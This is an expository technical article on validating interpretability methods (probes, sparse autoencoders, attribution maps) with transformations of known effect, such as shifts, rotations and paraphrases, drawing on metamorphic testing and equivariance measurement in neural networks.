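# Known input symmetries as ground truth for validating interpretability methods

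## What a known symmetry can and cannot stand in for

Interpretability methods are used to explain what a neural network has learned and how it turns inputs into outputs. Training sets the network's parameters, but nobody writes down what they represent, so for most networks there is no independent record to check an explanation against. One partial remedy is to change the input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output. For example, rotating a microscope image of a cell doesn't change the diagnosis, and reordering a list of numbers doesn't change its sum. If a method explains the network differently after such a change, an observer can spot the discrepancy without knowing which explanation is right, or whether either is.

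### Four kinds of method and a missing answer key

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called its activations. A probe is a small model trained to predict some property of the input from those activations. The simplest probe computes σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, w and b are fitted weights, and σ converts the result into a probability. High accuracy shows that the layer holds enough information to recover the property. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this does not show that the network uses the information, since later layers may not depend on it.

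A concept vector is a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent a human-understandable concept, such as stripes in a photograph. It is usually the weight vector of a linear probe that separates examples with the concept from examples without it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions without labels. It approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them, h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and nearly all the entries of z are zero. Each dictionary entry, together with its activation on a given input, is called a latent. A person or a language model must then infer what each latent represents from the inputs that activate it.

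An attribution map, or saliency map, scores each part of the input by how much it mattered to the output. Many methods compute these scores from gradients, which measure how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel or word. Here, "explanation" means whatever an interpretability method returns for an input, whether a map, a concept score or a set of active latents.

Researchers can test an image classifier's outputs against labelled photographs, but no comparable labels exist for its internal computation, and the outputs do not supply them. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical behaviour may compute in quite different ways, one using features that generalise and the other using brittle shortcuts. The labels used to train a probe describe the inputs, so they do not show what the network does with those inputs.

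The lack of ground truth is especially severe for SAEs. A typical dictionary has between 16,384 and 262,144 latents, and *DECODE* (2026), a study of how automated labelling of latents goes wrong, lists the absence of a correct description to check against as its first challenge. Different labelling models often produce contradictory descriptions of the same latent, and the scores for choosing between them are only proxies for correctness. Attribution methods have nearly as serious a problem. Evaluators commonly measure how well an explanation reproduces the model's predictions, but Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, observe that explanations with similar scores can disagree about what the model relied on. They cite a review that counted more than 400 evaluation metrics for such methods, which suggests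 that researchers haven't agreed on how to evaluate them.

### A heartbeat shifted in time

An electrocardiogram (ECG) traces the heart's electrical activity. If the recording starts half a second later, every peak shifts left by half a second, but the patient's heart is the same, so the diagnosis should be too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) uses this case to introduce a formal account of how explanations should behave when the model ignores the shift.

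The shift is a known-effect transformation, meaning a change to the input whose effect on the correct answer is known in advance. Some of these transformations change the answer in a specified way, as when negating a true statement produces a false one. A transformation that leaves the correct answer unchanged, as the shift does, is a symmetry.

Suppose a trace has four readings, (0, 5, 1, 0), and let g move every reading one place to the right, with the last reading wrapping around to the start. Applying g gives (0, 0, 5, 1), then (1, 0, 0, 5), then (5, 1, 0, 0), and a fourth application restores the original. These shifts form a group, which is a set of transformations where combining any two gives another member, every member has an inverse that undoes it, and doing nothing counts as a member. The four traces are the orbit of the first, meaning all the versions of it that the group can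 produce.

Now take two functions of the trace. The height of the tallest reading is 5 throughout the orbit. Such a function is invariant, which for a function f means

f(gx) = f(x)

for every input x and every g in the group. The position of the tallest reading behaves differently: it runs through 2, 3, 4 and 1. It changes, but by a fixed rule, so that anyone who knows the shift and the old position can work out the new one. This is equivariance,

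f(gx) = g′f(x),

where g′ is the change in the output that goes with the change g in the input. The two need not look alike. Here g moves readings along a list, while g′ adds one to a number and wraps from 4 back to 1. Invariance is the special case in which g′ does nothing.

An attribution map for a diagnosis that does not depend on timing should be equivariant, so a highlight on an abnormal peak should move with the peak when the trace shifts. A concept score for "irregular rhythm" should be invariant, because shifting the trace does not change how regular the rhythm is.

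### Checking answers against each other

Software testers also often lack an oracle, their term for a procedure that decides whether a program's output is correct. For example, it is hard to verify that a program has found the shortest route through a large road network, because the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the network's size. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed running the program again on a related input and comparing the two outputs. If every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from a to b must equal the shortest distance from b to a. If the program returns two different distances, it has a bug, even though the tester cannot tell which distance is wrong.

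Another of their examples shows how a correct answer can hide a fault. A program that solves systems of linear equations, Ax = b, contains a small error in the step that chooses which row to work from. Given a matrix with rows (1, 2, 3), (2, 2, 3) and (3, 3, 3), and b = (1, 1, 1), it correctly returns x = (0, 0, ⅓), and substituting this into the equations confirms it. Swapping the last two rows only reorders the equations, yet the program then reports that no solution exists. Swapping two columns exchanges two of the unknowns, so the correct solution should have those two entries exchanged. The row test checks invariance, and the column test checks equivariance.

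A known symmetry is one kind of metamorphic relation, a property that the correct outputs for two or more related inputs must satisfy. The review *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018) reports that such relations can come close to replacing an oracle. In a study of six programs, an average of three to six varied relations per program exposed at least 90% of the faults that an oracle could have detected. One simple relation is that two source programs that give the same output on some input should still do so after compilation. Testing this relation uncovered more than 100 faults in two widely used C compilers.

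The relations are necessary conditions for correctness, though, and no collection of them is guaranteed to be sufficient. A route-finder that returned a distance of 7 for every pair of towns would always pass the swap test. Varied relations help because a faulty program that satisfies one may violate another. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* therefore combines two kinds of edit. A "must-hold" edit adds a redundant clause to a problem, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. A "must-change" edit alters a condition that the answer depends on, for example by reversing a comparison. Must-hold edits alone would miss a language model that ignores the condition and repeats a memorised result.

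Applying this idea to interpretability adds a complication that the route-finder does not have. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) separates properties that an algorithm must have from properties that its users expect it to have. Violating a necessary property reveals a fault in the program, whereas violating an expected one shows only that the program differs from what its users expect. Invariance to shifts is an expected property of a diagnostic network unless the architecture builds it in. The expectation applies less directly to a method that describes the network, because the method is supposed to describe the network whether or not the network behaves as it should.

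### Four claims between the symmetry and the explanation

A symmetry test of an interpretability method therefore rests on a chain of claims, here with the ECG as the example:

1. **Task.** The correct answer respects the symmetry: a shifted trace calls for the same diagnosis.
2. **Output.** The model's output respects it: the network gives the shifted trace the same diagnosis.
3. **Layer.** The activations under study stay the same, or change in a predictable way.
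4. **Explanation.** A correct explanation therefore stays the same, or changes in the matching way.

Knowledge of cardiology establishes only the task claim. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish ground truth about the process that generated the data from ground truth about the model. If a network relies on a spurious cue, a correct attribution map highlights that cue. For example, if a network's training recordings from sick patients all happened to begin just before a beat, it might learn to diagnose illness from an early first peak. Shifting the trace would then change the diagnosis, and a map that changed with it would be accurate, but a tester who knew only the cardiology would mark the map wrong.

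Good overall accuracy does not rule this out. *From Principles to Practice*, a study of AI for satellite imagery, tested a network called TSViT on four relations that its predictions should satisfy, using 5,000 altered pairs of inputs for each. The relations were physical regularities and not all of them were symmetries, but the same point applies to symmetries. Despite strong aggregate accuracy, the network broke the relation tying its output to a vegetation index in 47.2% of cases, and broke two others in 18.3% and 21.4% of cases. An explanation that respected the vegetation relation in those failing cases would have misrepresented the network, even though the relation holds for real vegetation.

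The repair in that study also shows why a network's output can obey the relation even if its layers do not. It cut the overall violation rate from 24.1% to 3.8%, partly through extra training data and partly through a hard constraint that corrects the vegetation outputs after the network produces them. This constraint makes the final output obey the relation without changing any layer inside the network.

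The same thing can happen inside an ordinary network. Write the model as f(x) = r(h(x)), where h computes the activations of the layer under study and r is everything that follows. If h is invariant, f must be too, since r receives the same input either way. The reverse does not hold, because r may discard differences that h preserves. Suppose the layer copies the four-reading trace used earlier and the model outputs the largest entry. The output is 5 before and after the shift, but a probe that reads the layer's second entry gives 5 before and 0 after, because the peak has moved out of that entry. The layer is equivariant, so it would be wrong to require this probe's score to stay the same.

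Shifts of a copied list are easy to predict. A large network that has learned from examples to tolerate shifts may be less orderly. Some units may respond to early peaks and others to late ones, so that the outputs agree but no simple rule connects the activations for the original and shifted inputs. The tester then has no firm prediction to check the explanation against. Attribution methods that treat the network as a single function from input to output avoid this problem, but they still depend on the claim about the output.

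An unexpected change in the explanation counts against the method only when the output and layer claims hold. Even tests that bypass the task and compare explanations directly with the model's behaviour need careful interpretation. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) applied metamorphic relations to the attribution methods SHAP and LIME, on models that predict house prices and wine quality. One relation requires that changing a feature with a near-zero score should make little difference. On average, 26–33% of such features shifted the prediction or the explanation beyond the tolerance. The paper offers two possible reasons other than a faulty explainer. Every feature may matter somewhat, which a ranking cannot show, or a low-ranked feature may act through its interactions with others. The paper treats a violation as a reason for further analysis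 and does not call it a failure of the explainer.

A pass is ambiguous too. If shifting the trace changes the network's diagnosis but not the explanation, the method passes the symmetry test because it missed a real change in the network's behavior.

### Other places to find an answer

A more direct approach is to build a network whose workings are known. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to do this: compiling a simple program into a network's weights, or training an ordinary network under constraints that make it use a chosen mechanism. Both supply the content of the right explanation, which a symmetry cannot. However, *InterpBench* (2024), a benchmark of networks with planted circuits, warns that methods tuned on compiled networks may suit only their unnatural weights. Its own networks contain a known circuit but keep weights and activations close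 to those of naturally trained ones. *Pando* (2026) instead plants a known decision tree in a model's behaviour, and scores interpretability methods by how much they improve predictions of that behaviour over what an investigator could achieve from the outputs alone. The tree provides exact ground truth for what the model does, but not for every step inside it.

Synthetic data can provide ground truth for how much a model relies on part of an input. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend a scheme in which each image shows an artificial bird assembled from parts such as a beak and wings. Removing the wings and measuring the change in the model's output gives the importance of the wings to that model on that image. The wings can be removed cleanly because the image is synthetic, whereas cutting them out of a photograph means filling the gap with something that might confuse the network. The researchers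 applied the approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and found significant limitations in the nine methods they tested. Labels alone would provide less information, because knowing that the wings determine the species establishes what a network should use but not whether it does.

Human judgement is the oldest reference, and it can be applied to natural models. People can mark the region of an image that matters, or compare a new explanation with an expert's earlier analysis. Agreement with a person shows that an explanation is plausible to that person. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which examines AI systems that automate interpretability research, found that expert explanations can be subjective or incomplete, and that a system may match them because it has memorised the published analysis.

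Compared with a planted mechanism or an expert's judgment, a known symmetry provides very little information about any one explanation. It specifies only how explanations should relate to each other, and two wrong explanations can satisfy that relation. Its advantage is that testers can use it with natural networks and natural data, for as many inputs and transformations as they like, without planting a mechanism or asking an expert.

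Barez and colleagues evaluate interpretability findings on separate dimensions. One is stability, which includes agreement across paraphrases of the same text. Another is whether a method credits the components that drive the behaviour, and a third is whether those components are necessary and sufficient for it. Their paraphrase score compares how much a component's effect on the output varies between rewordings with the overall size of the effect. A component with a tiny effect still gets the maximum score of 1 if that effect is the same for every rewording.

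A more extreme example is a "map" that copies the heights of the ECG trace and calls them importance scores. It moves with every shift and satisfies f(gx) = g′f(x) exactly, but it doesn't use a network at all. Methods that aren't contrived raise the same worry. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, recounts that both saliency maps and SAEs yield plausible interpretations of untrained networks. This raises the question of whether passing a symmetry test is evidence that a method has found real structure in a network, or only that the method is consistent.

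## Choosing a transformation whose effect is known

The first of those four claims, that the correct answer respects the symmetry, concerns only the task, so a tester can examine it before running any network. How far to trust it depends on the transformation. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) contrasts two rules. One is that x² = (−x)², and a program can flip the sign of x exactly. The other is that replacing the keywords of a text with unrelated terms should change the output. This second rule is closer to a guideline, because someone has to decide which words are keywords and which terms are unrelated.

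| Kind | Examples | How surely the effect is known | A failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Reordering a set, renumbering the nodes of a graph, turning a square image by 90° | The operation loses nothing, so only the task can break the symmetry | A list of daily temperatures looks like a set, but its order shows the trend |
| Approximate | Rescaling an image, turning it by 30° | The operation alters pixel values slightly | A hairline fracture blurs into the bone |
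| Semantic | Paraphrase, translation, change of format | Each item needs a judgement about meaning | "Only Ann reported a fever" becomes "Ann only reported a fever" |
| Answer-flipping | Negation | Each item needs a judgement about meaning and about what the negation applies to | "Some birds can fly" and "some birds cannot fly" are both true |

The order is a rough one. Negating "Paris is in France" is safer than paraphrasing a long legal clause.

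Exact transformations only move values around. A clockwise quarter turn of an n × n image moves the pixel in row i, column j to row j, column n + 1 − i, and four turns restore the original. If A is the table recording which nodes of a graph are connected, renumbering the nodes changes it to PAPᵀ, where P is the matrix that does the reordering. This reorders the rows and columns together, because reordering only the rows would connect different nodes.

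When an image is rotated by 30°, most of the new pixels fall between old ones, so the software has to estimate their values, usually by averaging neighbours. A new pixel halfway between a black one (0) and a white one (100) becomes grey (50). Rotating the image back averages the values again and does not recover the sharp edge, so these rotations form a group only approximately.

### Where a supposed symmetry breaks

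Turning an image by 180° loses no information, but it makes a 6 look like a 9. In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) therefore judge a symmetry separately for each input. In digit recognition, they call the half turn correct for 0, because the label stays the same, incorrect for 6, and extrinsic for 4, because an upside-down 4 does not occur in the data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) treats the true answer in extrinsic cases as undefined. People would probably still recognise the 4, but a network trained only on upright digits may respond unpredictably, so testers should keep such inputs separate.

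Even whether a half turn changes a 6 into a 9 is debatable. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) counts a rotated 6 as a 6 that resembles a 9, citing evidence that classifiers can distinguish the two with high accuracy. This treats the label as the digit the writer wrote rather than the digit a reader would see. A tester has to choose between these definitions before the test, because the choice determines whether the half turn is a symmetry.

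Other symmetries depend on how people collected the data. Enlarging a photograph of a cat still leaves a photograph of a cat, since cats appear at every distance from the camera. But in microscope images taken at a fixed magnification, size in the image corresponds to real size, and an enlarged cell nucleus may determine the diagnosis.

Word order usually matters in text, but the effect of changing it depends on the sentence. Cho and colleagues collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks from 44 papers, and two of these relations concern swapping the names in a sentence. The swap should make no difference if the relationship between the people is symmetrical, as in "Ann is married to Ben", but should reverse the relationship if it is asymmetrical, as in "Ann is the mother of Ben".

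A paraphrase can also keep the facts but shift the emphasis. "Three of the ten patients died" and "seven of the ten patients survived" report the same outcome, but the second sounds more hopeful. When the scope of a word is ambiguous, a paraphrase usually keeps only one reading. For example, "All the tests did not pass" can mean that none passed or that some failed. Whether a substitution is harmless also depends on the task. Cho and colleagues note that replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings is harmless, while replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may raise its sentiment score.

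### Keeping the answer while changing a concept

A transformation can preserve the answer to a task but still change many of the concepts an interpretability method might report. Suppose a photograph shows a cat sitting upright and facing left, in front of a wall with horizontal stripes. Both transformations below leave the answer to "which animal is this?" unchanged.

| Concept | After a clockwise quarter turn | After mirroring left to right |
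|---|---|---|
| Cat | Still present | Still present |
| Upright | Absent | Still present |
| Facing left | Absent, the cat now faces up | Absent, the cat now faces right |
| Horizontal stripes | Absent, the stripes are now vertical | Still present |

A probe for "upright" should change its score after the quarter turn. A tester who knew only that the turn preserves "cat" and expected every probe's score to stay the same would reject a correct "upright" probe.

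The same thing happens in text. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (Chen and Besenk, 2026) gives the example of replacing "superb" with "good" in a review that says the acting was superb but the plot was weak. The overall label may well stay the same, but the praise is weaker. A concept score for "mentions acting" should stay constant, and a score for strength of praise should fall.

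The tester therefore needs a table like the one above, giving the expected response of each concept to each transformation. The tester has to write it before the test, because someone who has seen the results can easily find a reason why a concept should have changed. Some cells will have no definite entry, and the test should leave those out.

### Traces of the transformation

Transformations often change an input in ways unrelated to their intended effect. Rotating an image by 30° creates blank corners and some blur, and rescaling changes the amount of fine detail. Translation and paraphrasing introduce words and sentence patterns typical of the translator or model. If a researcher trains a probe for "tilted" on untouched upright photographs and digitally rotated ones, the probe can score almost perfectly by detecting blank corners. It may fail on a photograph taken with a tilted camera.

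Networks retain marks of this kind, including ones that people can barely see. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied 47 image encoders, networks that turn images into activations for other tasks. They altered images in known ways and trained linear classifiers on the activations to identify the alteration. For some encoders trained to match images with captions, the classifiers identified the level of JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing with over 80% accuracy. For the best encoders, they also identified which of four interpolation methods had resized the image, with accuracy well above the 25% expected by chance.

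The traces can also interfere with recognising what an image shows. Ramos and colleagues classified each image by its nearest neighbours in activation space. For some encoders, accuracy depended heavily on whether the images that shared the test image's compression level were from its class or from other classes. The interpolation method mostly made little difference, so a trace that a probe can detect doesn't always affect classification.

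In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigated why networks keep this information. They recompressed the ImageNet photographs so that each class tended to have its own JPEG setting, and varied the strength of this tendency. The stronger it was, the better a classifier could predict the JPEG setting from the trained network's activations. When setting and class were unrelated, the classifier did little better than chance. Similarly, if a transformation leaves a trace that occurs mainly with one label in a probe's training data, the probe can use that trace as a shortcut to predict the label.

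Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found such a shortcut in a probe meant to detect whether a language model's activations distinguish a test from ordinary use. The standard training data contrast benchmark questions with chat messages, which also differ in format. A probe trained on these data flagged 98.8% of benchmark questions as tests, but it also flagged 94.5% of ordinary user requests after another model had rewritten them in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions. Rewriting requests in an academic tone, without the rigid format, had almost no effect.

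Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, and the error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. The drop is good evidence that the first probe responded to format, but weaker evidence that the second detects testing, because the informal "test" prompts all came from one dialogue dataset that the probe may have learned to recognise. The experiment used one model with 8 billion parameters.

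Traces can hide an effect as well as create one. The rewriting model sometimes added answers to the questions, for instance in a field marked "Answer". The original probe flagged only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites before Devbunova removed these additions, and 94–95% afterwards.

The main remedy is to give every item the same processing, including items meant to stay unchanged. To compare an upright photograph with one turned by 40°, a tester can turn one copy by 20° twice and another by 20° forward and 20° back. This interpolates both copies twice, and cropping both to the same central circle removes the blank corners. For text, the tester can compare two paraphrases by the same model instead of a paraphrase and the original. If the probe's training data include transformed items, each label should have the same proportion of them.

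A method from Lawrence and colleagues helps find traces that nobody thought of. They transform a random half of a dataset, train a classifier to tell the halves apart, and measure its accuracy on new items. Accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no difference. Higher accuracy may come from a trace or from the content of the items. For example, if every photograph starts upright and the transformation picks one of four quarter turns at random, including no turn, an ideal classifier reaches 87.5% from orientation alone. Comparing originals with copies that were rotated and then rotated back removes this problem, because the two sets differ only in their processing.

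### Checking that a paraphrase keeps the meaning

Human raters provide the most direct check. For *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five annotators judged whether two versions of a question "ask the exact same thing". Their verdicts matched those of an automatic check on 96.9–98.0% of 1,072 pairs, depending on the benchmark. This figure does not measure how often the annotators agreed with each other. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) used three raters per pair, working independently. The raters came from the research group, so their instructions did not reveal which verdict would favour the dataset, and they finished before anyone had seen a model's results.

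Both sets of raters judged whether the task stayed the same. Two sentences can be requests for the same action but differ in tone, so raters in a test of concept scores need a narrower question, such as whether the new sentence expresses the same degree of certainty.

Automatic checks often rely on entailment, meaning that one sentence follows from another. They have to test both directions. "Ann owns a red car" entails "Ann owns a car", but the reverse does not hold, and a one-way check would miss the lost colour. Chen and Besenk use a model that estimates the probability of entailment and take the lower of the two values:

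M(x, x′) = min(P(x entails x′), P(x′ entails x)).

Human raters agreed that 94.7% of the variants accepted by this check kept their label. However, the check also rejected 66 of the 245 variants that the raters considered valid. The cut-off, chosen from the data, was only 0.08. One of the paper's examples turns "it provides a fresh perspective" into "it provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", which scores 0.65 and passes easily. Language models used as judges can also be too lenient. On 310 hand-labelled pairs, *SPARTA* (2025) found that its judge's main weakness was accepting invalid paraphrases. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) guards against this by keeping a paraphrase only when several model judges all accept it.

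A round-trip check translates a sentence into another language and back, then compares the result with the original. It can reveal lost information, as when "she is a doctor" comes back as "he is a doctor" from a language whose pronouns do not mark gender. But it can miss errors. If the translator mistakes a bank that lends money for a riverbank, the return translation may still contain the word "bank". The return step can also introduce mistakes, so a mismatch does not prove that the first translation was bad.

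Strict filtering favors near-copies, which are the safest paraphrases but barely test anything. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several paraphrasing models, using another language model to judge equivalence. The model with the highest share of equivalent paraphrases (99%) scored 0.48 for diversity, while the model with the lowest share (65%) scored 0.90. But a good paraphraser can largely avoid this trade-off. DeepSeek-V3 reached 96% equivalence with a diversity of 0.88.

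### How invalid variants distort the score

The share of valid variants depends heavily on how researchers make them. In Chen and Besenk's study, raters judged that 74–90% of variants kept their label, depending on the method. In *SPENCE* (2026), more than 85% of 300 paraphrased database questions kept their meaning. Raters of paraphrased agent instructions approved 319 of 328 (97.3%). Subject matter also has some influence. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), a language model compared paraphrased reasoning with the original and accepted 98% of paraphrases in science, 93% in mathematics and 92% in logic.

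Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on three language models and examined 967 apparent failures by hand. Only 62% were real faults, and the most common cause of false alarms was a bad transformation, such as a "misspelling" that turned "capital" into "apitpul". Invalid variants are far more common among failures than among variants in general, so this figure makes the transformations look less reliable than they are.

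Suppose a tester has 1,000 statements, each paired with a paraphrase, and expects a concept score to stay the same within every pair. In 100 of the pairs, the paraphrase has changed the concept. A perfect method gives different scores within each of those pairs and the same score within each of the other 900. The tester counts the 100 changes as failures, so the perfect method gets 90%.

In general, let q be the share of invalid pairs, e the share of valid pairs on which the explanation wrongly changes, and m the share of invalid pairs on which it wrongly stays the same. Then

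score = (1 − q)(1 − e) + qm.

If 10% of the paraphrases are invalid (q = 0.1), a perfect method, with no errors on valid pairs (e = 0) and no missed changes (m = 0), scores 0.9. A method that errs on 5% of valid pairs and misses 80% of the real changes scores higher, at 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.935. A method that always returns the same explanation scores 1. Over 1,000 pairs, a method that errs on 5% of valid pairs and catches every real change produces 45 genuine failures and 100 false alarms, so 69% of its apparent failures are false.

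Classifiers face a similar limit. Wang and colleagues prove that if the correct label varies within an orbit, an invariant classifier's error rate is at least the fraction of inputs whose label is not the most common one in their orbit. In one of their examples, two inputs in the same orbit have different labels and make up 40% and 30% of the data, so the error rate cannot fall below 30%.

The ceiling drops quickly if the test requires agreement across a whole group of paraphrases. If each statement has five paraphrases and each paraphrase independently has a 10% chance of being invalid, only 59% of groups (0.9⁵) contain no invalid paraphrase. Rerunning the test does not help, because invalid transformations often fail consistently. When Cho and colleagues ran each failing case ten times in total, 46% of the failures caused by bad transformations occurred every time, compared with 21% of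 the genuine faults.

The tester can estimate the highest score a perfect method could get by having raters check a random sample of pairs. Nine rejections out of 328 put the invalid share between about 1.5% and 5%, so a method that scored 96% on those paraphrases might have made no mistakes. Checking only the pairs that a method failed takes less work and removes false alarms, but it doesn't remove the passes that an insensitive method earned by missing real changes.

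## Checking whether the model respects the transformation

A well-chosen transformation establishes only the claim about the task. The claims about the output and the layer depend on the network, so the tester has to test both before judging an explanation.

### The output

The tester should compare the quantity being explained, which may be a probability or a logit (the raw score that the network converts into a probability). Comparing only the top class is too coarse. If a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 for a photograph and 0.55 for its mirror image, the top class is the same, but an attribution map for the "cat" score could reasonably change.

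Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, use a relative error,

‖f(x) − f(gx)‖ / (½‖f(x)‖ + ½‖f(gx)‖),

where f(x) is the list of logits for image x, g mirrors the image from left to right, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. They trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, on small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network that had seen mirrored copies during training had an error of 0.28, while a network with mirror symmetry built into its layers had an error of about 0.000001. Their accuracies were 90.1% and 89.9%, so accuracy gave no hint of the difference.

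The tester should take this measurement on the same inputs as the explanation test. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) found that image classifiers were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less so on medical images unlike anything in their training data. The output may also change a lot on a few inputs even when the average change is small. The tester can run the explanation test only on inputs whose output barely changes, and report the share of inputs kept.

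### Why the layers need a separate measurement

Bökman and Kahl give a minimal example of a network whose output is invariant although its first layer is not even equivariant. The first layer copies the first of two inputs, and the second layer multiplies it by zero, so the output is always 0 and swapping the inputs does not change it. But the swap changes the first layer's activation to the second input, which the first input does not determine. In their more realistic example, every image contains an important feature in several orientations, and a network can classify the images by recognising the feature in only one orientation. Its output is then invariant on those images although its layers are not equivariant.

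By contrast, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* that if a network is exactly equivariant from input to output and its parameters are identifiable, every layer must also be equivariant once inactive units, which don't affect the output, are set aside. Parameters are identifiable if any others that compute the same function differ only by harmless rearrangements, such as a reordering of the units. However, identifiability remains an open problem for deep networks with the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The theorem also doesn't cover skip connections, which carry activations past a layer, or specify how a particular network's activations will change.

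The evidence from trained networks is mixed. Bökman and Kahl mirrored every filter in a large image classifier, reordered the mirrored copy's channels to match the original, and averaged the two sets of weights. If the layers are equivariant, the averaged network should work about as well as the original. Averaging reduced accuracy by a relative 0.5% for a network trained with a penalty for changing its output under mirroring, and by 4% for a standard network without the penalty. Accuracy fell by 17% for DINO, a network trained without labels, even though its output error was lower than the standard network's (0.17 against 0.23). Some of that drop may come from the matching procedure, which sometimes pairs the wrong channels.

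*Probing the Equivariance of Image Embeddings* reports that six widely used image encoders retain enough information to identify dozens of transformations. It concludes that their good performance on altered images does not come from internal invariance.

### Fitting a map between activations

The most direct way to study a layer is to predict its activations for the transformed input from its activations for the original. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, look for a map M_g such that

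h(gx) ≈ M_g h(x)

for every image x, with the same map each time. Without further limits, this would be too easy to satisfy. If the activations contained all the information in the image, M_g could reconstruct the image, transform it and compute the activations again. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore require M_g to be simple, usually a matrix A plus a constant vector b. They run the network on n images and their transformed versions, then choose A and b to minimise

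(1/n) Σ ‖h(gxᵢ) − A h(xᵢ) − b‖² + λR(A),

where R penalises complicated matrices and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty matters because a layer with 1,000 activations needs a matrix with a million entries, which can easily overfit. Many transformations mostly reorder the activations, so Lenc and Vedaldi allow only a few non-zero entries in each row. They tested this on hand-designed image features for which a half turn of the image is exactly a reordering. The sparse regression recovered the reordering with no error. Ordinary least squares and ridge regression, which penalises large entries, both failed to find it, so a poor fit can result from the choice of regression.

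They then applied the approach to AlexNet, an influential convolutional network from 2012. They gave it transformed images, used a fitted map to compensate for the transformation at one layer, and let the remaining layers classify the result. For this experiment, they fitted the maps to minimise classification errors. The table gives the share of images that AlexNet misclassified. For untransformed images, the share was 43%.

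| Layer where the map acts | Mirrored left to right | Flipped top to bottom | Quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 44% | 75% | 75% |
| First convolutional layer | 43% | 43% | 44% |
| Third | 45% | 46% | 47% |
| Fifth | 44% | 51% | 53% |

A map at the first layer almost completely repairs the damage from a flip or a quarter turn, and maps at deeper layers repair less of it. For left-right mirroring, AlexNet does just as well without a map.

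The last result shows why the tester needs the identity map, which leaves the activations unchanged, as a baseline. If both the identity map and the fitted map predict h(gx) well, the layer is close to invariant. If only the fitted map does, the layer is equivariant but not invariant. If neither does, the tester has found no linear rule. These comparisons should use images held out from the fitting. They also need a second baseline that pairs each image with the transformed version of a different image, because a layer with nearly the same activations for every image would otherwise look invariant.

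Lower classification error also does not always mean lower prediction error. From the third layer onwards, the maps fitted for classification had lower classification error than the sparse regression but reproduced the activations less accurately. A probe reads the activations directly, so a test of a probe should use the prediction error.

The method needs a separate map for each transformation, except in groups built by repeating a single step, such as quarter turns. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that one matrix is enough for these groups.

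An early layer can be less predictable than a later one. Shahverdi and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce photographs, with a penalty that encouraged mirror equivariance, and then fitted linear maps. In a network that used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the typical error was 40% of the length of the activation vector after the first layer but only 11% after the next linear step. The error fell because many first-layer units come in pairs with opposite weights. Since GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z, the next step can subtract one unit from the other and recover the linear signal. In a network that used tanh in the first layer instead, the errors were 3% and 2%.

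### Very small transformations

Gruver and colleagues measure how quickly equivariance begins to fail as a transformation starts. Let g_t be a transformation of size t, such as a rotation by the angle t, and let g′_t be the change that it should produce in the output. They transform the input, compute the output and then undo the expected change:

F(t) = (g′_t)⁻¹ f(g_t x).

If f is equivariant, the two changes cancel and F(t) equals f(x) for every t. The Lie derivative is the rate of change of F at t = 0.

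For example, suppose a model's output should stay the same when the point (3, 4) is rotated about the origin. If the output is the squared distance from the origin, it remains 25, so its Lie derivative is 0. If the output is the first coordinate, rotation by an angle t changes it to 3 cos t − 4 sin t, so its Lie derivative, the rate of change at t = 0, is −4. To summarise a whole network, Gruver and colleagues average the squared length of the derivative over many images and divide by the number of outputs. The measure does not apply to mirroring, because no series of small steps turns an image into its mirror image.

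A study that measured equivariance in 410 image classifiers found that more accurate networks tended to be more equivariant to shifts. Among networks of similar accuracy, convolutional networks had no significant advantage over vision transformers, and many trained transformers were more equivariant than convolutional networks. This is surprising because shift equivariance is built into convolution, whereas a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and has to learn how they relate. The outcome depends on training, however. *REViT* (2026) reports much larger errors under rotation and reflection for transformers trained without transformed images than for networks with those symmetries built in.

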